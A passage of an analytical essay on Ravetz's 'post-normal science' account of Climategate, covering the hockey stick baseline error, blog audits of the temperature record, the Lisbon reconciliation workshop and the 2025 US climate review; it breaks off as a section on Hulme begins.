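On 9 February 2010 Ravetz published a much bolder essay, *Climategate: Plausibility and the Blogosphere in the Post-Normal Age*, on Watts Up With That, a popular skeptic blog run by Anthony Watts. A blog post titled *Climatology* (2010) reproduced the essay's central passage. Ravetz's argument has five steps.

1. Climate research was in a post-normal situation. It met all four conditions, and its policy implications had been "always present and strong", so it had never really been normal science.
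2. Its leading researchers were nevertheless constrained to work as if it were, and to treat "Planet Earth like a textbook exercise". Training in normal science gives little attention to uncertainty and quality, so they were badly prepared to manage either.
3. They combined this with what Ravetz called "evangelical science". They presented warming from carbon emissions as a proven fact, which left little room to admit uncertainty.
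4. They defended that position by dismissing critics and shutting them out. Ravetz wrote that they were "forced to break the rules of scientific etiquette and ethics", and that their power politics "inevitably became corrupt".
5. The critics did their checking on blogs instead. When the emails came out, material already on the blogs gave readers a context for them, and this turned "a very minor scandal" into a catastrophe.

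Ravetz's second step draws on an idea he had developed earlier with Funtowicz. In statistics, a Type I error is seeing an effect that is not there, and a Type II error is missing one that is. Funtowicz and Ravetz added a Type III error, in which the whole exercise has no relation to the real issue. An engineer would make this error by calculating the average sea level in 2100 to the nearest centimetre for a town that needs to know how high its worst storm surge will be. They considered the Type III error the typical mistake of people who use normal science in a post-normal situation, and thought modelling was especially prone to it.

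But the emails show refusals, threats to exclude papers and an attempt to have correspondence deleted, not Type III errors. Ravetz therefore had to explain how a misjudged problem led to bad conduct. He tried to do so with "evangelical science", a phrase he credited to Angela Wilkinson. In the essay he said the evangelists' thesis "effectively needs hockey-stick behaviour in all indicators of global temperature". If so, anyone who doubted one curve would threaten the whole case, and researchers would have a strong motive to keep doubters out.

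Krauss and colleagues connect this to the origin of post-normal science, which Funtowicz and Ravetz developed after the Chernobyl reactor and the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. In each case people had put great hopes in a technology and assessed its risks badly. Krauss and colleagues think Ravetz saw the same combination of a missionary attitude and a catastrophic failure to manage uncertainty in climate science. He compared the "war on carbon" with the wars on drugs and terror.

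Ravetz's remedy was to extend peer review to the blogs wherever that was sensible and possible. People affected by a policy problem would have a right to speak, depending on their expertise, and could help define the problem as well as check the answers.

This helps to explain why Ravetz published on a skeptic blog. If the blogs had become the extended peer community, he had to go there to get its judgment on his ideas. Krauss and colleagues think he chose the blog out of respect for the openness of debate outside science, and deny that the choice expressed his attitude to climate change. They add that a blog's informality let him be provocative and start an argument.

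Their reading is plausible, though they sympathized with him and were interpreting his motives. It is also a little generous, because the essay did cast doubt on climate science itself. Ravetz asked, "Are we really experiencing Anthropogenic Carbon-based Global Warming?" He thought the post-normal situation was too complex for any crucial experience to be likely to confirm or refute the claim, and that the consensus would probably depend on how much people still trusted science. Watts's readers could reasonably take this as support.

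The passage also conflates the claim that the world has warmed with the claim that carbon emissions caused it. Russell and colleagues tested much of the first claim with public data five months later. The second is harder to establish, but physics and measurements provide evidence about it whether or not anyone trusts the scientists.

### Which steps do the emails support?

The first step in Ravetz's explanation, that climate science is post-normal, does not depend on the emails, and other researchers had reached it long before. Krauss and colleagues report that Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch surveyed German and American climate scientists and in 1999 called climate science a case of post-normal science. The description fits climate policy well, but it fits some parts of climate research better than others. For example, the thermometer record since 1850 and estimates of temperature in the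 year 1100 both matter to the policy debate, but the estimates are far less certain.

The emails give the second step some support. Jones and his colleagues wanted critics to go through peer review, and the parliamentary committee found that climate scientists commonly left their data and code unpublished. These were the habits of a small specialist field, and they caused problems for the CRU once outsiders had a legal right to ask for information.

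But normal science has a rule that others should be able to repeat a calculation. Jones broke that rule when he asked why he should give his data to someone who wanted to find something wrong with it. His fault may have been doing normal science poorly.

*post normal science deadlines* (2012), a post on the blog of the American climate scientist Judith Curry, takes a view close to this one. Its author, who had already written a book about the emails, described the affair as one about freedom of information. Some requests sought data and others sought scientists' private correspondence. Normally, researchers share data and outsiders respect their privacy. In this dispute the scientists borrowed confidentiality agreements from business to defend withholding data, while their critics borrowed the rules for public business to demand private mail. The author saw this use of outside values as a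 sign that a science has become post-normal.

Ravetz thought the CRU had stuck to normal science, whereas this author thought both the CRU and its critics had left it. *Climatology*, the post that reproduced Ravetz's central passage, gives a third account, in which climate science was already using a post-normal approach but had gone wrong by excluding the extended peer community that should have kept it honest. All three accounts apply the same theory to much the same facts. The emails can hardly confirm one over the others, because each writer decided separately what to count as "normal".

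The third step rests mainly on Ravetz's view of climate policy, and some of the emails count against it. Briffa's private doubts about the early proxy data do not sound evangelical, and Russell and colleagues found that the IPCC's 2007 report made the uncertainty plain. The case for warming from carbon dioxide also does not depend on the hockey stick graph. Scientists have long known that carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas, as Ravetz acknowledged, and a warmer Middle Ages would not change that.

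The cover that Jones prepared for the World Meteorological Organization fits Ravetz's account better, because the doubts that specialists discussed among themselves did not reach the non-specialists who saw the graph. But one misleading cover does not show that the whole field was evangelical.

The emails contain real evidence for the fourth step, namely Jones's promise to exclude two papers and the campaign against *Climate Research*. Krauss and colleagues are more cautious about the wider charge of gatekeeping. They describe it as mostly an accusation by skeptics, who often mixed uncertain facts with gossip.

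Ravetz's words "forced" and "inevitably" go too far, because Jones and his colleagues had choices. Other people in the same situation behaved differently. Von Storch criticized both the hockey stick and the journal that had published an attack on it. Two American archives let anyone download station readings, even though the field was just as politicized in the United States.

The last step in the explanation concerns why the affair became so big. Blog readers who had followed the hockey stick dispute for years plausibly saw more in a phrase like "hide the decline" than other people would have, but that doesn't establish whether they were good reviewers.

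Ravetz also conceded that the contents of the emails "could be largely explained in terms of embattled scientists fighting off malicious interference". This rival explanation does not depend on his theory of post-normal science. He could still use that theory to explain the size of the scandal, but the concession left him much less reason to call the scientists' conduct corrupt.

Climategate alone is not much of a test of Ravetz's argument. A better test would compare research groups in several politically contested fields, some of which opened their data and methods to outsiders early while others kept to private peer review. If the open groups had similar scandals just as often, Ravetz would have been wrong about the cause. His essay does not say what result would have changed his mind, and the term "post-normal" is so flexible that it is hard for anyone else to specify one.

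The emails support a more modest claim, that the CRU researchers relied on habits that had worked among specialists but left them unprepared for hostile outsiders with legal rights. The emails don't show that the researchers were evangelists or that corruption was inevitable.

### Truth, quality and the 2011 paper

Many readers of the blog were hostile, and some blamed his theory for the conduct he was criticizing. Ravetz answered at length in a paper for the March 2011 special issue of *Futures* on post-normal science. The special issue originated in a symposium held in Oxford for his eightieth birthday in June 2009, five months before the emails appeared.

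In the paper, he repeated his explanation that the scientists had practised normal science without coping with uncertainty, and that the extended peer community had gained power on critical blogs. He acknowledged that some critics had accused post-normal science of helping to corrupt climate research by denying truth. He reprinted one of their essays in the paper and replied that he and his critics were on the same side, because both were committed to the integrity of science. He then reviewed how his ideas about climate change had developed, and ended with what he called searching questions about post-normal science.

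Ravetz was right that he and the skeptics shared some aims. Both wanted the CRU to be open with its data and to deal fairly with critics. But they disagreed about what integrity meant for scientists, and many skeptics thought it simply meant being faithful to the truth.

Ravetz found that answer unhelpful. In February 2011, the skeptic blogger Tallbloke published two short essays by him, and *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation. Part VII* (2011), a post on Curry's blog, drew readers' attention to them. In one, Ravetz asked what could replace "the ideal of Truth", given that working scientists learn that it is not a realistic goal. The other was about quality, his main concern for decades. Five years later, in *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, Ravetz (2016) still argued that people should give up the doctrine of scientific certainty.

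Ravetz argued that the quality of work depends on morale, because nobody can write complete instructions for every task, so people can always find ways around the standards imposed on them. Workers' morale depends in turn on what they see their leaders do, and "in that sense, corruption starts at the top".

Bad leadership explains the conduct at the CRU better than "evangelical science" does. Jones, who directed the unit, asked colleagues to delete correspondence, and the university's senior managers had failed to take responsibility for legal compliance. But bad leadership can damage quality in any organization, including a laboratory doing normal science, so this explanation gives little support to the claim about post-normal situations.

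Quality also cannot fully replace truth. Suppose two teams reconstruct the temperature of the twelfth century. An assessor can ask whether each team archived its data, stated its uncertainties and answered its critics, but these questions matter largely because careful work is more likely to get the temperature right. Ravetz could accept this and still say that nobody will ever know the true figure exactly. His critics still had reason to worry that a scientist who stopped aiming at truth might call work "high quality" for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

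Howard, another contributor to the same special issue, studied industrial chlorine chemistry and argued that current ways of making environmental decisions let technologists actively produce and exploit uncertainty. This complicates Ravetz's explanation, in which uncertainty is inherent in the problem and the experts' mistake is to hide it. If some participants manufacture doubt for their own purposes, experts who play it down may be making a mistake, or they may be responding sensibly to an opponent. Ravetz knew such opponents existed, since he wrote of "malicious interference", but they have almost no role in his five steps.

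### Post-normal situations and post-normal practice

In 2011 Krauss and his colleagues held a workshop in Hamburg called "Post-Normal Science: The Case of Climate Research". They received a great many proposals, on practical and political problems as well as philosophical ones. They avoided the usual division between skeptics and mainstream scientists and discussed questions that both sides recognized as open. After the workshop, a *Nature* editorial argued that businesses, regional planners and others who need climate information should have more say in what publicly funded researchers produce.

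The journal *Nature and Culture* published papers from the symposium in 2012, including Ravetz's essay on the workshop's significance. He began it with a critique of post-normal science based on what he called the effective criticisms on the blogs. In *Special issue on postnormal climate science*, Curry wrote that Ravetz's exchanges at Watts Up With That, where he "got hammered", led him to separate post-normal situations from post-normal practice.

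The CRU could be in a post-normal situation without ever having adopted post-normal practice. This distinction removes an apparent contradiction from Ravetz's diagnosis of "normal science in a post-normal situation", and it gives him an answer to people who blamed his theory for the scandal.

Ravetz had already used the phrase "post-normal situation" in the 2010 essay. Von Storch (2010) used it too, writing in *Lysenkoism* that climate science was in such a situation, as research on BSE, or mad cow disease, had been. He admitted that the terminology was not very well defined. He also asked how a scientific community "liberates itself from the limitations and constraints" of the situation, and looked for an example in Lysenkoism, the doctrine that Soviet authorities imposed on biology in place of genetics. Von Storch seems to have regarded the situation as a pressure that scientists should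 try to escape, whereas Ravetz thought they had to change their practice to meet it.

Other scholars also found the concept hard to define. Bray (2010), in *Para-normal?*, complained that it was hard to tell from the 1993 article what features a "post-normal age" would have. Turnpenny, Jones and Lorenzoni (2011), in *Where now for post-normal science?*, found that people had understood and used the idea in very different ways, including as a "cure-all" for a lack of democracy. Farrell (2010), in *Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West*, defended a closer link between description and recommendation, arguing that the call to democratize expertise was itself fundamentally empirical.

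The distinction did not end the confusion, even among Ravetz's allies. In their introduction, Krauss and colleagues call post-normal science a method for improving climate research. Two paragraphs later, they say it is an analysis of the conditions in which scientists work and complain that people mistake it for a normative practice. If it is a method for improving research, the people who call it normative are mostly right.

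Van der Sluijs was more specific about post-normal practice, which he divided into three parts: managing uncertainty, including kinds that can't be expressed as a range of numbers; accepting that several perspectives on a problem may be legitimate; and managing quality with the help of an extended peer community. Scientists would still have to get the facts right, but they would also have to explore what their ignorance means for the decision.

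At the CRU, this might have meant explaining on the 1999 cover where the tree-ring data ended and the thermometer data began, publishing the list of weather stations before anyone asked for it, and inviting critics to examine the data. The parliamentary committee and the Russell team recommended much of this in 2010 as good practice for any science, without using the theory. The theory's more distinctive proposal is to give people outside a field a regular role in judging the quality of its work.

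Silke Beck, writing in the same issue of *Nature and Culture*, argued that the IPCC had carried out the InterAcademy Council's reforms as if public trust depended on better communication. She wanted new forms of scientific appraisal aimed at wider publics. The reforms could be considered a success because they dealt with conflicts of interest and the treatment of dissent, even if, as she argued, they kept the assessment in the hands of experts.

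In the 2012 essay, Ravetz went further than his distinction required. He now thought climate science had a worse weakness than using normal methods on a post-normal problem. In his view, climate scientists had assumed simple causes and evidence, as one can in a controlled laboratory experiment, when they were studying the long-term behaviour of the whole climate. He blamed a prejudice that only mathematical and experimental sciences are "real" ones. He compared climate science with the financial models that had assumed risks followed a bell curve, and wrote that finance science had collapsed with a bang while climate science "seems to be going down with a whimper".

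None of this came from the emails, and the prediction has held up poorly. Krauss and colleagues wrote in the same issue that climate science had matured, with a broader empirical basis, more elaborate models and a growing consensus that humans were changing the climate. In 2021 the IPCC called human influence on warming unequivocal. Ravetz had a stronger case when he said that complex systems leave uncertainties that mathematics cannot remove, but climate scientists could accept that and still establish what was causing the warming.

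Ravetz was kinder to the scientists themselves. He wrote that contested sciences have "the seeds of tragedy" for people who enter them innocently, believing they need only speak truth to power. He asked readers to remember how much people have invested in their contested views, and to respect their struggles to keep their integrity when others attack their core beliefs. He also appealed for non-violence in debates about science and policy. This view is much milder than "inevitably became corrupt", and easier to reconcile with the fact that researchers wrote to each other about their doubts.

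## Did the critical blogs work as an extended peer community?

Ravetz believed the skeptic blogs had become the extended peer community of climate science. He wrote more about the bloggers' right to take part than about the quality of their work. Anyone can judge the work, though, because the bloggers published their findings and other researchers have since checked much of it.

Krauss and colleagues trace the climate blogs to McIntyre and others who began reviewing the hockey stick, and call the blogs a source of "both disclosure and gossip". Curry was more admiring. Her essay *Can scientists rebuild the public trust in climate science?* (2010), which she sent to several blogs at once, described a movement of "climate auditors", technically educated people who mostly worked outside universities and checked other people's research more than they produced their own. She wrote that they worked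 for free and had "no apparent political agenda".

### The hockey stick and the wrong average

The auditors published their best-known result in a journal, not on a blog. In *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, McIntyre and McKitrick (2005) reported a flaw in the statistics of Mann's 1998 reconstruction. *Geophysical Research Letters* published the paper on 12 February 2005, less than two weeks after McIntyre opened Climate Audit.

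Mann's team had tree-ring records from 70 sites in North America for the years back to 1400, and condensed them with principal component analysis, which replaces many series with a few that keep most of the variation. The software gives each site a weight and adds up the weighted series, choosing the weights so that the combined curve, called the first principal component, varies as much as possible. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Sites that rise and fall together get similar weights, so the first component usually shows the pattern that most of them share.

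Researchers normally use each series' average over the whole period, here 1400 to 1980, as the baseline for measuring its variation. Mann's code instead subtracted the average for 1902 to 1980. This makes little difference if a series' twentieth-century values are similar to its earlier ones. But if they are unusually high or low, the values for the earlier five centuries lie far from the baseline, and the code counts that distance as variation.

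An invented example with two sites and ten periods shows the effect. The last two periods stand for the twentieth century. Variation is the sum of the squared distances from the baseline.

| Site | First eight periods | Last two periods | Variation around the whole-series average | Variation around the average of the last two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wiggles) | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 10 | 10 |
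| B (hockey stick) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 6.4 | 32 |

Site A averages zero over all ten periods and over the last two, so its variation is 10 with either baseline. Site B averages 0.4 over all ten periods. Eight of its values lie 0.4 from that baseline and two lie 1.6 from it, so its variation is 8 × 0.16 + 2 × 2.56 = 6.4. Its last two periods average 2, and all eight earlier values lie 2 from that baseline, so its variation rises to 8 × 4 = 32. Because the two sites are uncorrelated, the first principal component is the site with more variation. The same measurements therefore give A with the usual baseline and B with the twentieth-century baseline.

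The real procedure also rescaled each series, a step the example leaves out. The procedure favored series that bend down as much as series that bend up, because squaring removes the sign. A later step in Mann's method fitted the component to thermometer readings and flipped it if it was upside down.

McIntyre and McKitrick measured the strength of the effect by running the procedure on random numbers. For each of 10,000 runs, they generated 70 series with no underlying trend but with the persistence of real tree rings, so that each value depended partly on earlier ones and the series could drift for decades. They called a result a hockey stick if its average for 1902 to 1980 differed from its overall average by at least one standard deviation. Hockey sticks appeared in 15.3% of the runs with the usual baseline and in over 99% with Mann's.

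In the actual data, 15 sites with bristlecone and foxtail pines accounted for 93% of the variance in the first component. The most heavily weighted site, Sheep Mountain, had over 390 times the weight of the least weighted one. With the usual baseline, the pines' distinctive pattern dropped to the fourth component, which explained less than 8% of the variation among the sites. This mattered because it was disputed whether the pines' recent growth recorded temperature. The scientist who collected most of the samples had co-written a paper that used them to look for the fertilizing effect of carbon dioxide.

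McIntyre and McKitrick also attacked the test Mann's team had used to validate the reconstruction. The team had compared it with late nineteenth-century thermometer readings not used for calibration. They scored the match with a measure called reduction of error, which is 1 for a perfect match and above 0 for anything better than guessing the average of the calibration years. The part of the reconstruction that began in 1400 scored 0.51, and the team had treated any score above 0 as significant. McIntyre and McKitrick calculated that pure noise put through the same procedure would reach 0.59 one time in a hundred. When they repeated the reconstruction, its squared correlation with the thermometer readings was only 0.02, so it tracked almost none of the year-to-year changes.

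The auditors found the unusual baseline in code on Mann's public file server. The 1998 paper had described the method as conventional, so a referee who read only the paper could not have found the problem. This is good evidence for one of the auditors' main demands, that researchers should publish their code.

### How much did the error matter?

Mann had replied before the paper came out. In a RealClimate post signed mike (2005), *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick*, he denied that the baseline had created the hockey stick. He argued that anyone using the ordinary baseline had to keep more components, including the fourth, and that the hockey stick then reappeared.

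This reply is partly right, because the pines' pattern was in the data and the baseline only moved it from a minor component to the dominant one. But if the fifteenth-century result needed the fourth component, it depended on a few sites in one region, and readers of the 1998 paper could not have known that.

Huybers (2005), in *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"*, reproduced the critics' statistical results and accepted that the method exaggerated trends in the last century. He was an oceanographic researcher at Woods Hole and belonged to neither side.

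The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) gave the most authoritative judgment. The committee agreed that Mann's version of principal component analysis "tends to bias the shape of the reconstructions" and did not recommend it. But the method did not seem to unduly influence the hemispheric estimate, because researchers who avoided principal component analysis got similar curves. The committee thought the choice of proxies mattered more. For the years before the sixteenth century, the reconstruction depended strongly on data from the Great Basin in the western United States.

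The National Research Council committee also found that published reconstructions generally underestimated their uncertainties. It had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the past 400 years. It called the same claim "plausible" when extended to the past thousand years. It had even less confidence in the statement by Mann's team that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade of the millennium and 1998 the warmest year. Fewer than 30 proxy series with yearly values went back further than the year 1000.

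Wahl and Ammann tested the criticisms one by one, leaving out disputed proxies and changing the disputed processing steps. They concluded that a correction of no more than about a tenth of a degree was justified for the early fifteenth century, and that the finding of unusual warmth in the late twentieth century still held. They had a stake in the dispute. Jones had wanted both of them to delete their emails about the IPCC report, and they had written the unpublished paper that Briffa cited in it. But they released their code, so anyone could check their calculation.

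Later work changed the shaft of the hockey stick more than its blade. Some researchers used methods designed to preserve slow changes, and the National Research Council reported that temperatures over the past one or two thousand years may have varied about twice as much as earlier curves suggested. Briffa and Osborn avoided the statistical argument by counting how many of 14 records from around the Northern Hemisphere were unusually warm at the same time, and found that the twentieth century stood out. In 2008 Mann and his colleagues published a reconstruction with many more proxies and again found recent warmth anomalous compared with at least the previous 1,300 years. In 2021 the IPCC concluded with high confidence that the world had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period in at least 2,000 years.

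These studies share some of the same trees and ice cores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. But a faulty baseline in one 1998 program cannot explain all their results. McIntyre and McKitrick were right about the error and about Mann's team having been too confident about the Middle Ages, but they did not show that the Middle Ages were warmer than today.

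### Checking the thermometers

The bloggers also examined the thermometer record, where it is easier to say who was right. In August 2007 McIntyre noticed that some American station readings in NASA's data showed a sudden jump at about January 2000. He wrote to NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which found that it had switched from adjusted to unadjusted versions of the readings. It thanked him and corrected the data within days, lowering its US temperature figures for 2000 to 2006 by about 0.15°C.

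The new figures put 1934 slightly ahead of 1998 as the hottest year in the contiguous United States, though the difference was too small to mean much. The contiguous United States covers less than 2% of the Earth's surface, so the correction changed the global average for the years it affected by only two or three thousandths of a degree. Conservative commentators nevertheless presented it as evidence against global warming. McIntyre had done what Ravetz hoped outsiders would do, but most of the people who publicized his finding misjudged the size of the correction.

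Anthony Watts organized a survey that came closer to the "local knowledge" in the theory of post-normal science. Hundreds of volunteers photographed more than a thousand American weather stations and recorded which ones stood near air conditioners, car parks and other heat sources. Professional climatologists had no such survey. Watts expected it to show that bad sites had exaggerated the warming. A 2011 paper he co-authored found that poor siting did affect the trends in daily highs and lows, but in opposite directions, so the trend in average temperature was nearly the same at good and bad sites.

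The Berkeley Earth project went further. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had publicized McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism in 2004 and thought skeptics had raised fair questions about the thermometers. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth assembled a team to calculate the temperature record from scratch. Curry was a member, and a foundation run by the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch provided part of the money. Watts said in advance that he would accept the result even if it proved him wrong.

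Skeptics had complained that the existing groups used too few stations, adjusted the readings by hand and ignored the heat of growing cities. Muller's team used data from about 39,000 stations, over five times as many as the main existing collection. They split a station's record wherever it had a gap or a sudden jump and treated the parts as separate stations, so that nobody had to decide how to adjust it. They also compared the full set with stations far from any built-up area.

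In October 2011 they reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which closely matched estimates from NASA, the US National Climatic Data Center and the CRU. City heat was real but had no detectable effect on the global trend, because cities cover so little of the land. This filled one of the gaps Russell and colleagues had left in their test.

Watts did not accept the result, objecting that the team had publicized its papers before peer review and had analysed a longer period than his station survey supported. The first complaint was reasonable, but odd coming from a movement that had long argued for checking science outside the journals. In 2012 Muller announced that he no longer considered himself a skeptic and that humans had caused almost all the warming. Curry thought his argument about the cause was too simple, but she had signed the paper that established the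 warming itself.

It is hard to think of a fairer test of the critics' objections to the thermometer record than Berkeley Earth, and the CRU record passed. Berkeley Earth did not cover tree rings or the Middle Ages.

### What else the blogs carried

Climate Audit was not typical of the blogs that discussed the emails. Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at the University of Nottingham, studied a wider group of bloggers in *'Climategate': Paradoxical metaphors and political paralysis*. She searched a commercial database for blog posts that used the word "climategate" between 18 November and 18 December 2009 and found 921, compared with 792 news articles in English. Conservatives wrote nearly all of the blog posts, with about ten coming from liberals.

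Nerlich first read the posts for any kind of metaphor, then picked out 97 passages that described climate science in terms of religion. These passages called theories "dogma" or "gospel", scientists "high priests", and their critics "heretics". Opponents of climate policy had argued for years that the science was too uncertain to act on, and Nerlich was struck that some now argued against acting because the scientists were too certain and agreed with each other too much. She also noticed that bloggers who said no evidence could shake the scientists' faith took a few emails as proof that the science was a fraud.

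Nerlich's study has clear limits. Her search term favored people who already believed there was a scandal. The database left out two of the most influential blogs, Watts Up With That and Delingpole's, as well as readers' comments. Nerlich also wrote as an opponent of climate denial and ended with advice on how to counter it. The 97 passages of religious metaphor she extracted can have come from at most 97 posts, so roughly nine in ten posts contained none that she extracted.

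Nerlich's evidence covers how some bloggers argued, but hardly addresses whether other bloggers checked the science well. It is awkward for Ravetz, though, because when he accused climate researchers of "evangelical science" on Watts's blog, he made the same comparison with religion that she found among people who wanted to dismiss the research altogether.

Some opponents harassed climate scientists directly. Jones said in February 2010 that he had received death threats and had thought about suicide. That August, Mann opened an envelope at his office and found white powder, which proved harmless. The Australian National University moved climate researchers to more secure offices after they received abusive messages. Reports sometimes exaggerated the danger there. Australia's privacy commissioner read 11 of the university's emails in 2012 and found plenty of abuse but no clear threat to kill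 anyone. There is no sign that the auditors sent such messages, but an extended peer community has no editor to exclude people who do.

The bulk requests are harder to judge. In July 2009 McIntyre posted a template for asking the CRU about its confidentiality agreements with foreign weather services, and readers each filled in the names of a few countries, which produced that month's flood of requests. The requests were lawful, and the CRU's earlier refusals had helped provoke them. But McIntyre could have sent one request covering every country. Splitting it among dozens of readers made much more work for the unit without producing any more information, so at that point the campaign had become a form of pressure.

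### The Lisbon workshop

Ravetz tried to bring the two sides together in person. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre paid for a workshop on "reconciliation in the climate change debate", held at the Gulbenkian Foundation in Lisbon from 26 to 28 January 2011. Curry (2011) writes in *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation in the Climate Change Debate* that Ravetz conceived it with Funtowicz, van der Sluijs, Ângela Guimarães Pereira of the Joint Research Centre and the climate scientist James Risbey.

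Twenty-eight people took part, including McIntyre, McKitrick, Curry, Risbey, Krauss and the blogger Tallbloke. The best-known IPCC author was von Storch, who gave a talk titled *Climate Science: Can we overcome the big divide?* (2011). But few of the scientists the blogs had attacked were there to respond.

Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA and a founder of RealClimate, was one of those who declined. Rabett (2011), a pseudonymous blogger who mocked the meeting, reproduced the correspondence. The organizers had proposed to discuss the Medieval Warm Period, ice, climate sensitivity (how much the world warms when carbon dioxide doubles) and temperature data, while trying to "stay off the policy issues". Schmidt answered that the real conflict was over what to do about emissions, and that the scientific quarrels were "proxy arguments for political positions". He suggested they look for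 policies that both sides could support for other reasons, such as cleaner air or energy security.

The journalist Fred Pearce, who attended the meeting about trust, then wrote in *New Scientist* that Schmidt had refused because "the science was settled so there was nothing to discuss". Schmidt had not written that, and he called the claim "completely made up" in a letter of protest that Curry (2011) printed in *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation*. McIntyre said he had watched Pearce read Schmidt's email at dinner, so Pearce had misreported an email he had seen.

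Schmidt was largely right about politics, since nobody can derive an emissions policy from the temperature in the year 1100. But he was too dismissive when he later added that it was "not salient" whether a tree-ring series was online. McIntyre and McKitrick could find the faulty baseline only because Mann's data and code were available.

Curry described the meeting in an earlier post under the same title. Participants talked politely in groups of seven or eight, but an expert in nonviolent communication the organizers had brought in "didn't go over very well". Despite the invitation, nobody tried to examine the details of any scientific dispute. Instead, they discussed how to assess competing claims and drew up principles such as transparency, mutual respect and better ways to admit mistakes. One participant suggested a joint statement, but Curry and others objected, and the group issued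 none.

Curry thought the main benefit was that such different people had met. Pearce was less impressed, and Kloor's *Climate Whine Fest?* quotes his view that people had spent much of the time "bitching rather than conciliating". Watts's readers mostly rejected the whole idea. Kloor's *Watts Readers to Climate Reconciliation* quotes one who declared that this was a war.

Curry's account of the skeptics helps explain why reconciliation was so hard. One scientist at the workshop had wanted to negotiate with a small group of leading skeptics, but the skeptics replied that they had no organization and disagreed among themselves. Nobody could therefore make an agreement that bound the blogs in the way a journal's rules can bind its referees.

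Four months later the Joint Research Centre held another workshop in Lisbon, on science and digital media. The report, *Science in a Digital Society* (Guimarães Pereira, 2012), noted that the internet let extended peer communities form but that social media could also "enable collective delusions". Supporters of post-normal science had become more cautious about the blogs than Ravetz had been in 2010.

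### When the critics advised the government

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had run a fracking company, chose five researchers to write a review of climate science for the government. Two of them, Curry and McKitrick, had taken part in the Lisbon workshop fourteen years earlier. The others were the physicist Steven Koonin and the satellite temperature specialists John Christy and Roy Spencer. All five had criticized mainstream assessments.

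The Energy Department published their work on 29 July 2025 as *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that many climate models predict too much warming, that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term increase in the United States, and that aggressive cuts in emissions might do more harm than good. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited the review when it proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The agency had defended that finding after Climategate.

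More than 85 scientists, coordinated by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, answered in early September with a rebuttal of over 400 pages. They went through the review chapter by chapter and accused its five authors of using evidence selectively, misrepresenting the papers they cited and repeating already refuted arguments. The US National Academies concluded separately that the evidence for the 2009 finding had grown stronger. The five had invited comments and said they would respond to serious criticism, but the department dissolved the group that month.

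The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act over how the department had set up the group. The act requires official advisory committees to have a fair balance of views, hold open meetings and make their records public. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken this law. He did not rule on the science. In February the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew the 2009 finding anyway, relying mainly on a new reading of the Clean Air Act.

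President Trump had meanwhile adopted much of the auditors' vocabulary. His executive order of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires federal agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, skeptical of its own assumptions and subject to unbiased peer review. Few scientists would object to these standards, and the parliamentary committee had asked the CRU for some of the same things. The order also puts a senior appointee at each agency in charge of enforcing the standards. Thousands of scientists protested that this let political officials overrule research they disliked.

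Two months after the president issued an order demanding transparency and unbiased peer review, the Energy Department published a report by a hand-picked group that had worked in private.

### Can anyone tell scrutiny from political use?

Motives and money are poor guides for judging critics, and it is more useful to look at what a critic does with a particular finding. Koch's foundation helped pay for Berkeley Earth, which confirmed the warming. McKitrick found a real error in 2005 and twenty years later helped write a review that the government used to attack climate regulation. The error is still real, but finding it doesn't make the review right.

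The size of an error is probably the easiest thing for an outsider to check. McIntyre's correction of the NASA data changed seven years of one country's temperatures by 0.15°C. Anyone who said this undermined global warming, rather than reporting it as a correction of that size, was using it for another purpose. The same applies to the faulty baseline, which weakened one reconstruction of medieval temperatures but had no bearing on whether carbon dioxide causes warming.

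A willingness to publish unwelcome results is another good sign. Muller did so, and so did Watts in the 2011 paper on weather stations, although he then rejected Berkeley Earth. It is a bad sign when every possible finding supports the same policy. No scientific finding could have changed the minds of bloggers who opposed action first because scientists were unsure and then because scientists were too sure. It is just as bad a sign when a campaigner for emission cuts cites every heatwave as proof of climate change and dismisses every cold winter as weather.

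Critics can also be judged by whether they accept the rules they want others to follow. McIntyre and McKitrick published the scripts for their simulations along with their paper. The Energy Department's group advised the government without the open meetings and records that the law required. The department was mainly responsible for that, but the group's members had agreed to work that way.

These signs often appear too late to help. Nerlich followed a discussion of the emails that peaked within two weeks. Russell and colleagues took nearly eight months to publish their test of the temperature record, and Berkeley Earth took almost two years to report. By then, most people with an opinion about the CRU had formed it without either result.

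## How did "post-normal" become a term of abuse?

Ravetz took his theory to Watts Up With That so that an extended peer community could judge it, and many of its members decided that he was part of the problem. Critics had already begun attacking post-normal science in 2007, more than two years before the emails came out. They mainly cited a newspaper article by Mike Hulme, who later wrote with Ravetz for the BBC.

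### Trading truth for influence

In *The appliance of science*, printed in *The Guardian* on 14 March, Hulme (2007) discussed a book by Fred Singer and Dennis Avery, who blamed most of the past century's warming on a natural 1,500-year cycle driven by the sun. Hulme first rejected the book's thesis as wrong on ordinary scientific grounds. He then used the idea of post-normal science to explain why people so often argue about facts when they really disagree about values. He thought Singer and Avery were using scientific arguments to promote unstated values. He said the same perspective was needed to understand James Lovelock, who had predicted the collapse of civilization within a couple of generations.

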